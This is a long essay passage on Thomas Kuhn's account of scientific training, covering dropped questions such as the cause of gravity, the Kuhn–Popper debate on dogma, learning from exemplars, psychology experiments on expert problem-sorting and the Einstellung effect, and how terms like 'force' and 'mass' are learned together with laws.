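Dropping the question had benefits. By the 1740s electrical researchers could speak of attraction at a distance without expecting ridicule, and they came to recognise that a charged body can charge another without touching it, an effect they had previously put down to leakage or electrical "atmospheres". Chemists who believed that some substances attract each other more strongly than others began to look for new reactions and devised experiments nobody had imagined before.

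Chemists also gave up a problem. In the eighteenth century they expected a theory to explain why some substances are acidic, metallic or combustible. They attributed these qualities to a few "principles" in the substances. One was phlogiston, which they thought burning bodies release. They said that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do because every metal contains phlogiston. The reform that Antoine Lavoisier began eventually did away with these principles, although Lavoisier himself still thought that oxygen makes substances acidic. Chemistry lost some of its explanations, which philosophers now call *Kuhn loss*. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds.

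Physicists who thought of light as a wave assumed that it must travel through some material, which they called the ether, and many of the ablest tried to design a mechanical model of it. James Clerk Maxwell believed in the ether too, but his electromagnetic theory of light did not explain how it worked and made an explanation harder to find. Many physicists at first rejected the theory for that reason. They then found that they could not easily do without the theory, and in the early twentieth century they stopped trying to design an ether. By then Maxwell's insistence on a mechanical ether looked like lip service, though Kuhn stresses that Maxwell had meant it. Physicists trained after such a change may not realise that their predecessors took the question seriously.

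Researchers had better reasons for dropping some of these questions than others. Asking what carries light assumes that something does. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity did not require an ether, so physicists had grounds for rejecting that assumption. Nobody had comparable grounds for thinking that gravity has no cause, or that nothing explains why copper is red. Researchers could not answer those questions, and they gradually stopped treating the lack of an answer as a fault in their theories.

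Scientists later returned to both questions. Einstein explained gravitational attraction in his general theory of relativity, and chemists used quantum mechanics to explain the colours of substances and why some are solid and others liquid. Kuhn concluded that scientific standards had neither risen nor fallen when people dropped these questions, because no external standard exists by which to judge. His examples suggest, as a rough test in hindsight, that a question was reasonable all along if it later gets a good answer. That does not mean chemists in 1850 should have kept trying to explain the properties of substances, since they had no quantum mechanics. But a student who hears only "this is not a question for chemistry", and not "we cannot answer this yet", has no reason to return to the question when better tools arrive.

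In Kuhn's view, newcomers learn a field's theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture". Patton's *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* therefore treats scientists' education as a key part of Kuhn's explanation of incommensurability, arguing against Moti Mizrahi, who thinks Kuhn has no good argument for it. According to Kuhn, members of rival schools each find that their own approach does fairly well by their own criteria and that the other falls short. No approach solves all the problems it sets, so they also have to argue about which problems were more important to solve. The dispute over gravity fits this description, but despite the difference in standards, Newton understood what his critics wanted explained and tried to explain it.

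### Kuhn and Popper on dogmatic teaching

Kuhn defended this kind of training, even though it can lead a whole community to drop questions that have answers. Kindi's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* describes a talk Kuhn gave in 1959 at a conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent. The psychologists there praised divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. Kuhn replied, in what became *The Essential Tension*, that science depends just as much on convergent thinking, which builds a tradition, and that a scientist has to be both "a traditionalist and an iconoclast". He pointed out that science students work from textbooks, on problems very similar to the ones they have just seen solved, and attempt no research of their own until their doctorate.

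Kuhn used stronger language in a 1961 talk, published as *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, saying that students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are entering. Yet he also thought that firm commitment helps make the sciences "the most consistently revolutionary of all human activities".

He argues in part that commitment makes detailed work possible. People will spend hours on a jigsaw puzzle only if they believe the pieces fit together, and they must not trim them to fit. For about sixty years after the *Principia*, astronomers could not get Newton's law of gravity to give the right orbit for the Moon, and some proposed changing the law. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and that astronomers had misapplied it. If most of them had given up on the law earlier, they would have abandoned a good theory because of a mathematical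 error.

Kuhn's other argument is that commitment makes failures visible, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can tell that something has gone wrong. Mercury's orbit departed from the predictions of Newton's theory by less than a sixtieth of a degree per century, which nobody could have noticed without first calculating those predictions in great detail.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should try to refute their own theories, was appalled by the normal scientist Kuhn described. In *Normal Science and Its Dangers*, published in 1970 in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he agreed that these scientists exist and thanked Kuhn for pointing them out, but he felt sorry for them. He wrote that a scientist like this "has been badly taught" and is "a victim of indoctrination", having learned to apply a technique without asking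 why it works. They reminded him of engineering students he had heard about in the 1930s, who wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience and felt uneasy about any theory still in dispute. Popper wanted all university teaching to encourage critical thinking, and thought that science and even civilization would be in danger if Kuhn's kind of scientist became the norm.

Popper also denied that one theory normally dominates a scientific field, as Kuhn claimed. He said that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity, and that their supporters had argued fruitfully throughout. Kuhn's answer to this kind of example was that no single community was responsible for the theory of matter until about 1920. Specialists could therefore disagree about it and still share a matrix, as chemists did when they argued over atoms. Masterman, who worked in computing, sided with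 Kuhn and called the existence of normal science a "crashingly obvious fact" to anyone who tries to do research. She also assumed that scientists ought to work the way they do, which Popper disputed.

Popper and Kuhn were closer on method than Popper's tone suggests. Popper conceded that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are, which is very nearly Kuhn's point about the Moon. But he would not accept one ruling dogma for long periods, or the idea that people can discuss things rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals. He said that we are prisoners of our theories, but that we can break out whenever we try, into a "better and roomier" framework.

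Kuhn's two arguments support a thorough education better than they support a dogmatic one. An astronomer has to know what Newton's theory predicts to notice the misfit in Mercury's orbit, but does not have to believe the theory or remain ignorant of its rivals. Kindi supports Kuhn by citing the philosopher Stanley Cavell and the art critic Clement Greenberg, who held that artists change conventions for the better only after mastering them. That may well be true, but it is also an argument for mastery rather than dogma. Dogma might still be necessary for motivation, since students who know all of a theory's weaknesses may not want to spend ten years working out its details. Kuhn thought students would have more doubts if their teachers covered a theory's failures as well as its successes. An experiment could test whether they would also do worse research, but neither Kuhn nor Popper offered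 evidence on this.

In *Normal Science*, Schindler argues that Popper misread Kuhn and that many of Kuhn's admirers still do. On this reading, Kuhn called scientific education dogmatic, but not the research. The word "dogma" and related words occur only twice in *Structure*, in remarks about ancient Greek science and theology. Kuhn later refused to let anyone reprint *The Function of Dogma*. He agreed to join the 1965 conference, where he debated Popper, only if the organisers removed "Dogma" from his session's title. Schindler admits one awkward exception, a paper in which Kuhn describes normal science as giving up critical discourse, and attributes it to Kuhn's wish to draw a contrast with Popper.

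Schindler also thinks that working scientists have good reasons for their loyalty. Their theory has solved problems, no rival does better, and every theory has some misfits, so rejecting any theory with a misfit would leave them with none. They don't ignore the gaps, either. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers kept looking for this shift until they observed it in 1838.

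This defends practising scientists well, but it defends their teachers less well. Kuhn wrote that students accept theories "on the authority of teacher and text, not because of evidence". Schindler replies that students can judge for themselves once they know enough, and that training can influence people strongly without making them unable to criticize it. Both points are true and count against the strong version of the thesis, but a scientist can still believe a well-supported theory mainly because a teacher did. Schindler's defence also depends on there being no better alternative, and scientists whose training left out the alternatives are badly placed to know whether there is one.

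Kuhn's defence works best in a mature field, where experiments and observations can show that an approach has failed. He insisted that "nature cannot be forced into an arbitrary set of conceptual boxes". Astronomers could compare their calculations with the sky, so the Moon's orbit could vindicate Newton's law and Mercury's could count against it. In his later view, the competing schools in a pre-paradigmatic field lack the kind of matrix that sets challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a sufficiently clever person will succeed. Such a school can train its students as firmly as physicists do, but the students have less reason to expect that their puzzles have solutions, and may not find out if they have gone wrong.

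The reception of Kuhn's own book may be an example. In *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, Matthews (2022) says that science education researchers embraced *Structure* after the second edition of 1970 without examining it closely, while many philosophers and historians were rejecting it. Matthews, a severe critic of Kuhn, blames the field's lack of training in the history and philosophy of science, not individual researchers. Kuhn later modified many of his more striking claims, but according to Matthews, this went largely unnoticed in science education.

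## How solved problems teach researchers what resembles what

Physics students often read a textbook chapter, feel they understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn knew this from his own time as a student. He noticed that students nearly always get stuck turning the words of a problem into equations. They get unstuck by seeing the new problem as like one they have already met, and after that only the mathematics is left. He thought that doing problems mainly teaches students to see the likenesses their community accepts.

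If Kuhn was right, exemplars give researchers practice and also teach them which problems are alike, and therefore which methods to try on an unsolved problem.

### One law, many equations

Students who know a law may still not know which equation to write for a problem, because physicists seldom use a law such as f = ma in its general form. For a falling stone, the force is the stone's weight, mg, and the acceleration is d²s/dt², the rate at which its speed changes, so the law becomes mg = m d²s/dt². For a pendulum, only part of the weight pulls the bob along its arc, and the law becomes mg sin θ = −m d²s/dt², where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical and s is the distance along the arc from the lowest point. The minus sign shows that the force pulls the bob back toward that point. For two weights joined by springs, the law becomes a pair of equations, each of which includes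 the positions of both weights. Kuhn called laws that change form in this way "generalization-sketches".

Students cannot get from one of these equations to the next by algebra alone. They also have to identify the forces and their directions. Even with a list of every version of the law, they would still have to know which one to use. Physicists can often agree on the right equation for a problem none of them has seen before, yet textbooks contain very few rules for choosing it. Kuhn found that when philosophers ask scientists for such rules, the scientists usually deny that the rules matter and sometimes become inarticulate. Any rules they do offer may vary from one scientist to another, and all of them may be faulty.

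### From a rolling ball to a jet of water

Kuhn saw the same thing in the history of mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on another slope, however steep. He learned to see the ball as similar to a pendulum bob with all its weight at a single point. The bob also falls on one side and climbs to the same height on the other.

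A real pendulum, such as a swinging rod, has its weight spread out. Christiaan Huygens wanted to know how long one of Galileo's point pendulums would have to be to swing at the same rate. He imagined the rod as many point pendulums stuck together, with the bonds between them dissolving in mid-swing. Each piece would then rise as far as its own speed could carry it. The outer pieces would go higher than the inner ones, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height where it started. For a uniform rod one metre long that hangs from one end, the matching point pendulum is about 67 centimetres long.

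Daniel Bernoulli then asked how fast water runs out of a hole in a tank, and found a way to see the water as similar to Huygens's pendulum. Over a very short time, the centre of gravity of all the water sinks slightly. Bernoulli imagined each particle then rising separately as far as its speed could carry it, and reasoned that the centre of gravity must rise as far as it had sunk. If the tank is wide and the hole is small, almost none of the water outside the jet moves, and the fall is the same as if a little water had dropped from the surface to the hole, a distance h. A particle with speed v can rise v²/2g, so v²/2g = h and v = √(2gh). Water leaves a hole 1.25 metres below the surface at just under 5 metres per second.

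According to Kuhn, Bernoulli managed this without any help from Newton's laws. But the chain does contain something like a law, Huygens's explicit assumption that the centre of gravity of a group of weights cannot rise by itself above its starting height. Bernoulli could have borrowed this principle along with the picture of the pendulum. The principle does not mention water, though, so he still had to see that drops of water could be treated like the pieces of a rod.

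An exemplar can also suggest a question and make one answer look right before the evidence is in. The philosopher Alexander Bird (2020), in *Comprendiendo los paradigmas de Kuhn a la luz de la ciencia cognitiva*, gives the example of electrical attraction. Newton had shown that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so eighteenth-century physicists expected electrical force to follow a law too, and probably the same one. Franz Aepinus proposed an inverse-square law with no experimental evidence. Charles Stanhope's demonstration of it was faulty but widely accepted. When Charles Augustin Coulomb measured the force, other scientists had trouble repeating his experiment, and some got different laws from the same apparatus. In Bird's view, Coulomb and many of his contemporaries took the likeness to gravity as strong evidence for the law. They were right, but the same likeness would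 have made a wrong law look convincing.

### Swans, geese and ducks

Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so a philosopher will want to know in what respect a student finds two problems similar. Kuhn thought this was the one question to avoid, because any answer would be a rule. Students could then learn the rule, and working through exemplars would add only practice.

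To show that people can learn to recognise a likeness without a rule, Kuhn imagined a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds. His father points out a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, then calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more corrections, Johnny can identify these birds as well as his father can, though he may be unable to say what a swan is.

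Kuhn argues that Johnny now perceives the birds differently. At the start of the walk, two swans looked as different to him as a swan and a goose. By the end, the length and curve of the neck stand out, other features have faded, and the birds fall into separate groups. He has also learned that the groups have gaps between them, since nobody has shown him anything halfway between a swan and a goose. Johnny learned this classification from his father, and their community had already found it useful.

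Suppose a philosopher now gives Johnny definitions, which in effect draw a boundary around each group. If the boundaries are tight, a new swan that differs slightly from all the earlier ones may fall outside them, and Johnny won't know what to call a bird he would otherwise have recognised at once. If they are wide enough to fill the space between the groups, he can name every possible bird but loses the information that there are no swan-geese. Boundaries in between will work for a while, but he may have to move them each time he sees another swan. All three sets of definitions fit every bird he has already seen, but they change how he responds to the next one.

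Kuhn thought rules were sometimes useful. If Johnny met a series of birds intermediate between swans and geese, he would need a definition to separate the two. If he had good reason to think colour was a reliable guide, the rule "all swans are white" could save him time, though it would mislead him in Australia, where there are black swans.

The story is a thought experiment, and Kuhn claimed only that his explanation of it was plausible. He was also starting to test the idea with a computer program that gave each string of digits a position in a space, where nearby positions counted as similar. If the user specified which strings belonged together and which apart, the program could find positions that formed those groups.

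### The same idea in numbers

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky later developed a more exact version of this idea, the generalized context model. In this model, a learner remembers labelled examples and compares each new case with them. Every case has a position on each of several features, and the similarity between two cases is

similarity = exp(−c × weighted distance).

To get the weighted distance, you multiply the difference between the two cases on each feature by the attention the learner pays to that feature, then add up the results. The attention weights sum to 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The probability that the learner gives the new case label A is its similarity to A divided by the sum of its similarities to A and B.

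Suppose Johnny has seen one swan and one goose, and scores birds from 0 to 1 on neck length and whiteness. The swan (A) is at (1, 1), with a long neck and white feathers. The goose (B) is at (0, 0), with a short neck and dark feathers. He now meets a bird at (0.8, 0.1), which has a long neck but is almost black. Let c = 5.

If he gives the neck a weight of 0.9 and the other feature 0.1, the new bird's distance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 from the swan and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 from the goose. The similarities are exp(−1.35), or about 0.259, and exp(−3.65), or about 0.026. The probability that he calls it a swan is 0.259 / (0.259 + 0.026), or about 0.91. Other weights give very different probabilities.

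| Attention to neck and colour | Distance from swan | Distance from goose | Probability of "swan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A learner who attends to necks and one who attends to colour would both label the original swan and goose correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They have seen the same examples and agreed so far, but they will disagree about the black bird, and they may not know beforehand that they differ.

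Another labelled example could reveal the difference between the two learners. If the father points to a white goose with a short neck, at (0, 1), the learner who attends to necks has only about a 2 percent chance of calling it a swan, while the learner who attends to colour has a 98 percent chance. Being corrected gives the second learner a reason to attend to necks instead. Students whose teacher never shows them a white goose don't get this correction. So what they learn to see as similar depends on how varied their examples are, as well as on how many they have worked through.

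The model illustrates Kuhn's idea but does not prove him right. Whoever sets it up must choose the features beforehand, whereas physics students also have to find out which features there are. The weights also specify in what respect things are similar, a question Kuhn wanted to avoid, although the learner need not know the answer. A simple rule such as "swans have long necks" would sort all four birds just as well, so we cannot tell from correct answers alone whether someone is using examples or a rule.

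### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, tested whether training changes which problems look alike. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped 24 textbook problems on cards by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first.

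The two groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the experts and 8.6 for the novices, but they put different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked nothing alike but both relied on the conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, possibly because they had to analyze each problem further before placing it.

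In a later part of the study, two physicists and two novices talked through how they would approach such problems. One problem asked for the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it. After reading only that the block was "dropped from a height", one physicist was already considering conservation of energy, and she eventually equated the block's energy at the top with the energy of the compressed spring. One novice thought of the formulas for weight, F = mg, and for springs, F = −kx, and set them equal because both contained F. That gives the point where the block could rest on the spring, but a falling block goes past this point before it stops. He had an A in the course, but the problem reminded him of the wrong formulas.

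The experts seem to have read the same words as the novices but interpreted them differently. Chi and colleagues asked eight more novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The two groups circled many of the same words, though the experts mostly circled fewer. But the experts talked about features such as a "before and after situation", which the problems did not mention and the novices almost never brought up.

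Later researchers have had trouble repeating the sorting result. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2016) gave 25 problems to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 professors. They found a large overlap between the graduate students and the introductory students taking calculus-based physics. Only seven of the original problems survived, which they gave to one class of 109 students. Half of the original novices had made a group for inclined planes, compared with only 19 percent of this class on those seven problems. None of the original novices had used Newton's second law as a group, but 18 percent of the class did.

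Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have forgotten their physics by the time they took part. This seems unlikely, since Chi and colleagues say the volunteers had only just finished the course. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) suggests instead that physics teachers changed what they emphasised because of the original study. Chance may also have played a part, since that study had only eight novices.

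Wolf and colleagues asked 18 physics professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems. Most of the variation was unrelated to expertise. Some people, "stackers", made a few large piles and often put a problem in more than one, while others, "spreaders", made many small piles. Wolf and colleagues also report, from an informal survey of physics education researchers, that attempts to repeat the 1981 experiment fail more often than not and that nobody publishes the failures. In one attempt they describe, Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students and 20 professors with several sets of problems. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from ordinary textbook problems. The experts sorted by physical principle only in sets where Veldhuis had given each problem one obvious object and one principle, and even then the novices did not simply sort by object.

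The 1981 study seems to have become an exemplar itself for researchers who study exemplars. By 2012, more than 3,000 publications had cited it, and psychologists had applied its method to subjects from wine tasting to dinosaurs. Wolf and colleagues admit that physics educators "hold a firm belief" in the difference between experts and novices even though it is hard to measure.

The sorting experiments still give some support to the weak version of the thesis, that training shapes what researchers notice. The size of the effect is uncertain, and none of the experimenters followed the same people through their training. The experiments do not support the middle version, that researchers are mostly unaware of this influence, because the experts could explain their piles by naming the laws involved.

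The evidence is mixed on the strong claim that people cannot grasp alternatives while they hold a framing. When Chi and colleagues asked a physicist to talk about inclined planes, she began with the laws and then described the ramps and blocks much as a novice had. She could still see them as a beginner does, although Fleck's account of perception might lead us to expect that she had lost this ability. But Wolf and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Singh asked graduate students to sort problems as their own introductory students would. The graduate students sorted the problems better than real introductory students did, so they could not fully put aside what they had learned.

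### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The same skill can lead people astray when a new problem looks like an old one but has a better solution. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure water with three jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, you can get 100 units by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems of this type, the participants had to get 20 units from jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, but filling the first jug and pouring off 3 is much easier.

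Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* that more than 80 percent of Luchins's participants missed such shortcuts. When Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shortcut could solve, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised the long method. This shows more directly than the sorting studies that solving a few problems can change what people see, because the two groups differed in what they had just practised, not in years of education.

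Solving water-jug problems is very different from exercising professional expertise, so Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with two ways to win. One, the smothered mate, took five moves. It is a famous manoeuvre in which a player sacrifices the queen and then checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the three-move win was possible. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second position.

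| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International Masters | 3 of 6 | all |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | all |
| Candidate Masters | 0 of 11 | all |
| Class A | not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0 of 8 |

The Candidate Masters rank about three standard deviations above the average player and would almost never lose to one. When the smothered mate was available, they did no better than average players did when it was not. Twelve other experts did not expect this. After seeing both solutions, they predicted that 59 percent of Candidate Masters and 74 percent of Masters would find the shorter one.

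All the players said that they had looked for something shorter after spotting the smothered mate. To check this, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of a new group of players. According to their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), these players were Candidate Masters, and again none of them found the short win when the familiar one was available. While they believed they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking at squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win.

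The mismatch between what the players said they were doing and where they were looking is the best evidence here for the middle version. A more charitable reading is that they kept looking at the old squares because they were trying to find a quicker form of the same attack. They would then have been searching, as they reported, but in a narrower area than they realised.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. They tracked the eyes of 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at that part of the board, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. None of the experts chose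 it, and both groups gradually turned their attention away. The players could drop a familiar idea once they saw that it failed. They were more likely to get stuck when it worked fairly well, because they then had no clear reason to keep looking.

Neither experiment supports the strong version. The Masters and Candidate Masters found the short win once the familiar one was gone, so they could understand it. Blocking an idea for a few seconds or minutes is also a much smaller effect than a framing held for a whole career. But the effect seems to last beyond the first position. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to find the short win once it was the only one left, while comparable players who had not seen the first position took 37 seconds.

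Another experiment more closely matches Kuhn's idea that training on particular exemplars determines which solution people see. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Pertti Saariluoma in which 12 players solved several smothered-mate problems and then saw a position with two shorter wins. Ten of them missed both. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter wins, and the other half practised problems that used the other. When they saw the position again, each group found the win it had practised and overlooked the other. The study was small and the practice was brief, but all the players saw the same position, and the win they found depended on which problems they had just solved.

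### Examples, schemas and habits

Kuhn had little psychology to draw on in 1962. He relied partly on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. People needed about four times as long to identify the impossible cards correctly. Some confidently reported a six of hearts, and others saw a colour in between, such as purple. Bird calls this evidence indirect and at best suggestive, since it shows that experience affects perception but not that scientists reason from exemplars.

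Bird (2012) thinks that later research has made Kuhn's theory more credible. In *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, he argues that training with exemplars gives scientists habits of thought, which he calls "quasi-intuitive" connections. An Aristotelian who sees something moving infers at once that something is causing the motion. A Newtonian makes this inference only if the motion changes. Neither has to work it out from a theory. Beginners in physics may know and believe Newton's laws, but in their everyday descriptions of motion they still think more like Aristotelians. Bird notes that this changes by graduate school.

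Bird compares the skill to the way art experts can tell at a glance who painted a picture. They learn this by studying many paintings, and often cannot say exactly what they are responding to. But they can be wrong. Max Friedländer, a noted art historian who trusted such first impressions, was right only about half the time. Bird concludes that experts judge better when they also examine the painting closely, and he thinks the same holds in science.

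In *Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory* (2000), the philosopher Thomas Nickles draws on artificial intelligence research and reads the early Kuhn as anticipating two later ideas. One is *case-based reasoning*, in which a program or a person solves a new problem by finding a similar old case and adapting its solution. The other is that people store *schemas*, general outlines abstracted from many cases. Nickles thinks these ideas also expose an ambiguity in what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. A physicist who solves a new pendulum problem may be recalling a particular solved problem, or using a general outline after forgetting the problems it came from.

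The ambiguity affects what we can conclude from the sorting experiments. Bird cites Chi and colleagues' result in support of Kuhn, but the experts in that study named their piles after general laws, not particular solved problems. This looks more like schemas, or even rules, than like Johnny and his swans. Kuhn could reply that the novices knew the laws too but couldn't see where each one applied. That is fair, but the experiment does not show that the experts got this ability from exemplars rather than from lectures, teaching or longer acquaintance with the theory. Bird suggests that beginners start by copying particular solutions and form schemas after using them many times, which is plausible, but he describes it as a conjecture.

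Bird reports that Nickles also finds two gaps in Kuhn's account. First, Kuhn's exemplars are all successes, while programs that reason from cases usually store failures too, because it is useful to know when a likeness doesn't hold. A student trained only on successes may learn where a method works but not where it fails. Second, exemplars change over time. Students today learn Newtonian mechanics from problems quite different from those in Newton's *Principia*, because physicists have reworked the old examples in the light of new ones.

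The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded laboratory meetings and found that analogies were important to the scientists' reasoning. Most were close ones, such as using what they knew about one organism to think about another. This fits Kuhn's picture of normal science, in which researchers stay near problems they know how to solve. However, it does not show where the scientists learned to make these comparisons.

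### Experts also see more than novices

The experts in the physics experiments noticed things that the novices missed, and these were usually what mattered for the solution. A novice with no framing for a problem is not open to every solution. More often, like the student with the falling block, he or she picks up whatever happens to be in the problem statement. So training is not simply a slow loss of imagination, although Kuhn sometimes wrote as though it were. Bilalić and colleagues quote his remark that the people who invent new paradigms have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field".

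The chess results support the same conclusion. All the Grand Masters saw the smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the shorter win in a median of seven seconds. They did not search longer than the players who failed. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the Grand Masters knew the less familiar pattern well enough to recall it quickly. More expertise made players less likely to get stuck, and the strongest players seem to have got past the first exemplar because they knew more of them.

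Bilalić and colleagues also doubt much of the earlier evidence that experts are rigid, because it often came from testing experts outside their own field. In one well-known study, waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass. But drawing water levels isn't part of their expertise in serving drinks, and a more careful replication found the opposite result. In another study, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word puzzle when baseball suggested misleading answers, but the puzzle had little to do with being good at baseball.

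This defence of experts has a limit, because both solutions in the chess problem followed the ordinary rules of chess. The Grand Masters had to find a better move without rethinking the game, whereas a scientific revolution is more like a change in the rules. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. The experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes in the game's structure, while the novices had more trouble with changes in its appearance. The experts still played the altered game better.

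## How technical vocabulary limits the questions that get asked

The bridge experts knew that somebody had changed the rules. Newcomers to a science may not notice that they are picking up rules along with its vocabulary, because learning a word feels like just learning what something is called.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck thought that a technical term is a slogan as well as a name, and that mastering it feels like admission to a group. His 1935 book gave "vitalism" in biology and "specificity" in immunology as examples. He said that readers who meet these words in a scientific text immediately become friends or enemies instead of examining the words logically. Everyday words can have a similar effect when specialists borrow them, as "reward" may in alignment theory.

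People who have worked hard to master a term have a reason not to ask whether their group needs it, because outsiders ask that kind of question. Fleck did not measure how often this happens, and this motive would explain only why people are reluctant to ask certain questions. Kuhn's later work suggests that a vocabulary can also make a question hard to express.

### Learning words together with laws

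In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn describes how students learn the words "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's mechanics. They must already have words for objects, places, times, speeds and accelerations, but definitions play almost no part in learning the new words. Teachers show or describe situations and talk about them in sentences that contain the new words, and some of those sentences are laws of nature.

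To use the term "force", beginners have to learn that forces act on a falling stone and a spinning top as well as on a thrown ball. The only motion without a force is motion in a straight line at constant speed, which nobody can see properly on Earth. Kuhn still remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to convey the idea. Most students learn it from Newton's first law, from which they learn both how undisturbed bodies move and what "force" means.

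Students then learn to measure forces with a spring balance, which requires two more laws. By Hooke's law, the stretch of the spring is proportional to the force, and by Newton's third law, the weight pulls on the spring exactly as hard as the spring pulls on the weight. By the time students can use "force" as physicists do, they have accepted three laws. They had little chance to doubt these laws while learning them, because they needed the word "force" to state the doubt.

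### Two routes to "mass"

Kuhn thought that students could learn "mass" in more than one way, and that the way they learned it could matter years later. In the standard approach, they learn it through Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. They apply a known force to a body, measure its acceleration and divide the force by the acceleration. They then learn the law of gravity, by which two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses, as a discovery about the world. In the other approach, students first learn mass as whatever makes bodies attract one another, then discover the second law by experiment.

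| | Mass learned with the second law | Mass learned with the law of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| How to find a body's mass | Divide force by acceleration | Measure its gravitational attraction |
| What students find by experiment | The law of gravity | The second law |
| What they can consider revising | The law of gravity | The second law |

Suppose a force of 10 newtons gives a body an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so by Newton's second law its mass is 5 kilograms. A 5-kilogram body weighs about 49 newtons on Earth, but this one weighs 59, as a 6-kilogram body would. People who learned mass with the second law will say that the mass is 5 kilograms and that gravity pulls on it too strongly, so they will look for a mistake in the law of gravity. People who learned it with gravity will accept the same measurements but say that the mass is 6 kilograms. They will look for a mistake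 in the second law, because 10 newtons should have produced an acceleration of only 1.67 metres per second squared.

In Kuhn's example, the anomaly is in the motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. He says the first group would be "bound by language" to keep the second law and the other group to keep the law of gravity.

Until something like this happens, Kuhn says, the two groups understand each other completely. They use the words for the same objects and situations, and they accept the same laws. They differ only about which laws are partly a matter of meaning, and this difference never comes up in ordinary scientific conversation. He compares them to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates, so that they give different numbers for Chicago but find the same city.

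"Bound by language" seems too strong even at the moment the anomaly appears. Physicists already have the terms "inertial mass" for mass measured using the second law and "gravitational mass" for mass measured using gravity, and Kuhn uses both to explain his example. Anyone who has the two terms can state either revision. The vocabulary limits only people who have not yet seen that they need two words, though nothing in their daily work would prompt them to look.

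Kuhn also says he is only supposing that students take one route or the other. Real students usually learn from a mixture of examples, and can then adjust one law while the other laws keep the meanings of the words steady. The history of physics fits this better than the strict version. When the motion of the Moon's perigee seemed to disagree with Newton's theory, Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity before he found that a mathematical error had caused the mismatch. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed a change to Newtonian dynamics to explain why stars far out in galaxies move faster than Newton's laws predict from the visible matter. Physicists can read this proposal as a change to either the law of gravity or the second law, and they have explored both. Most of them had presumably learned mass in the standard way.

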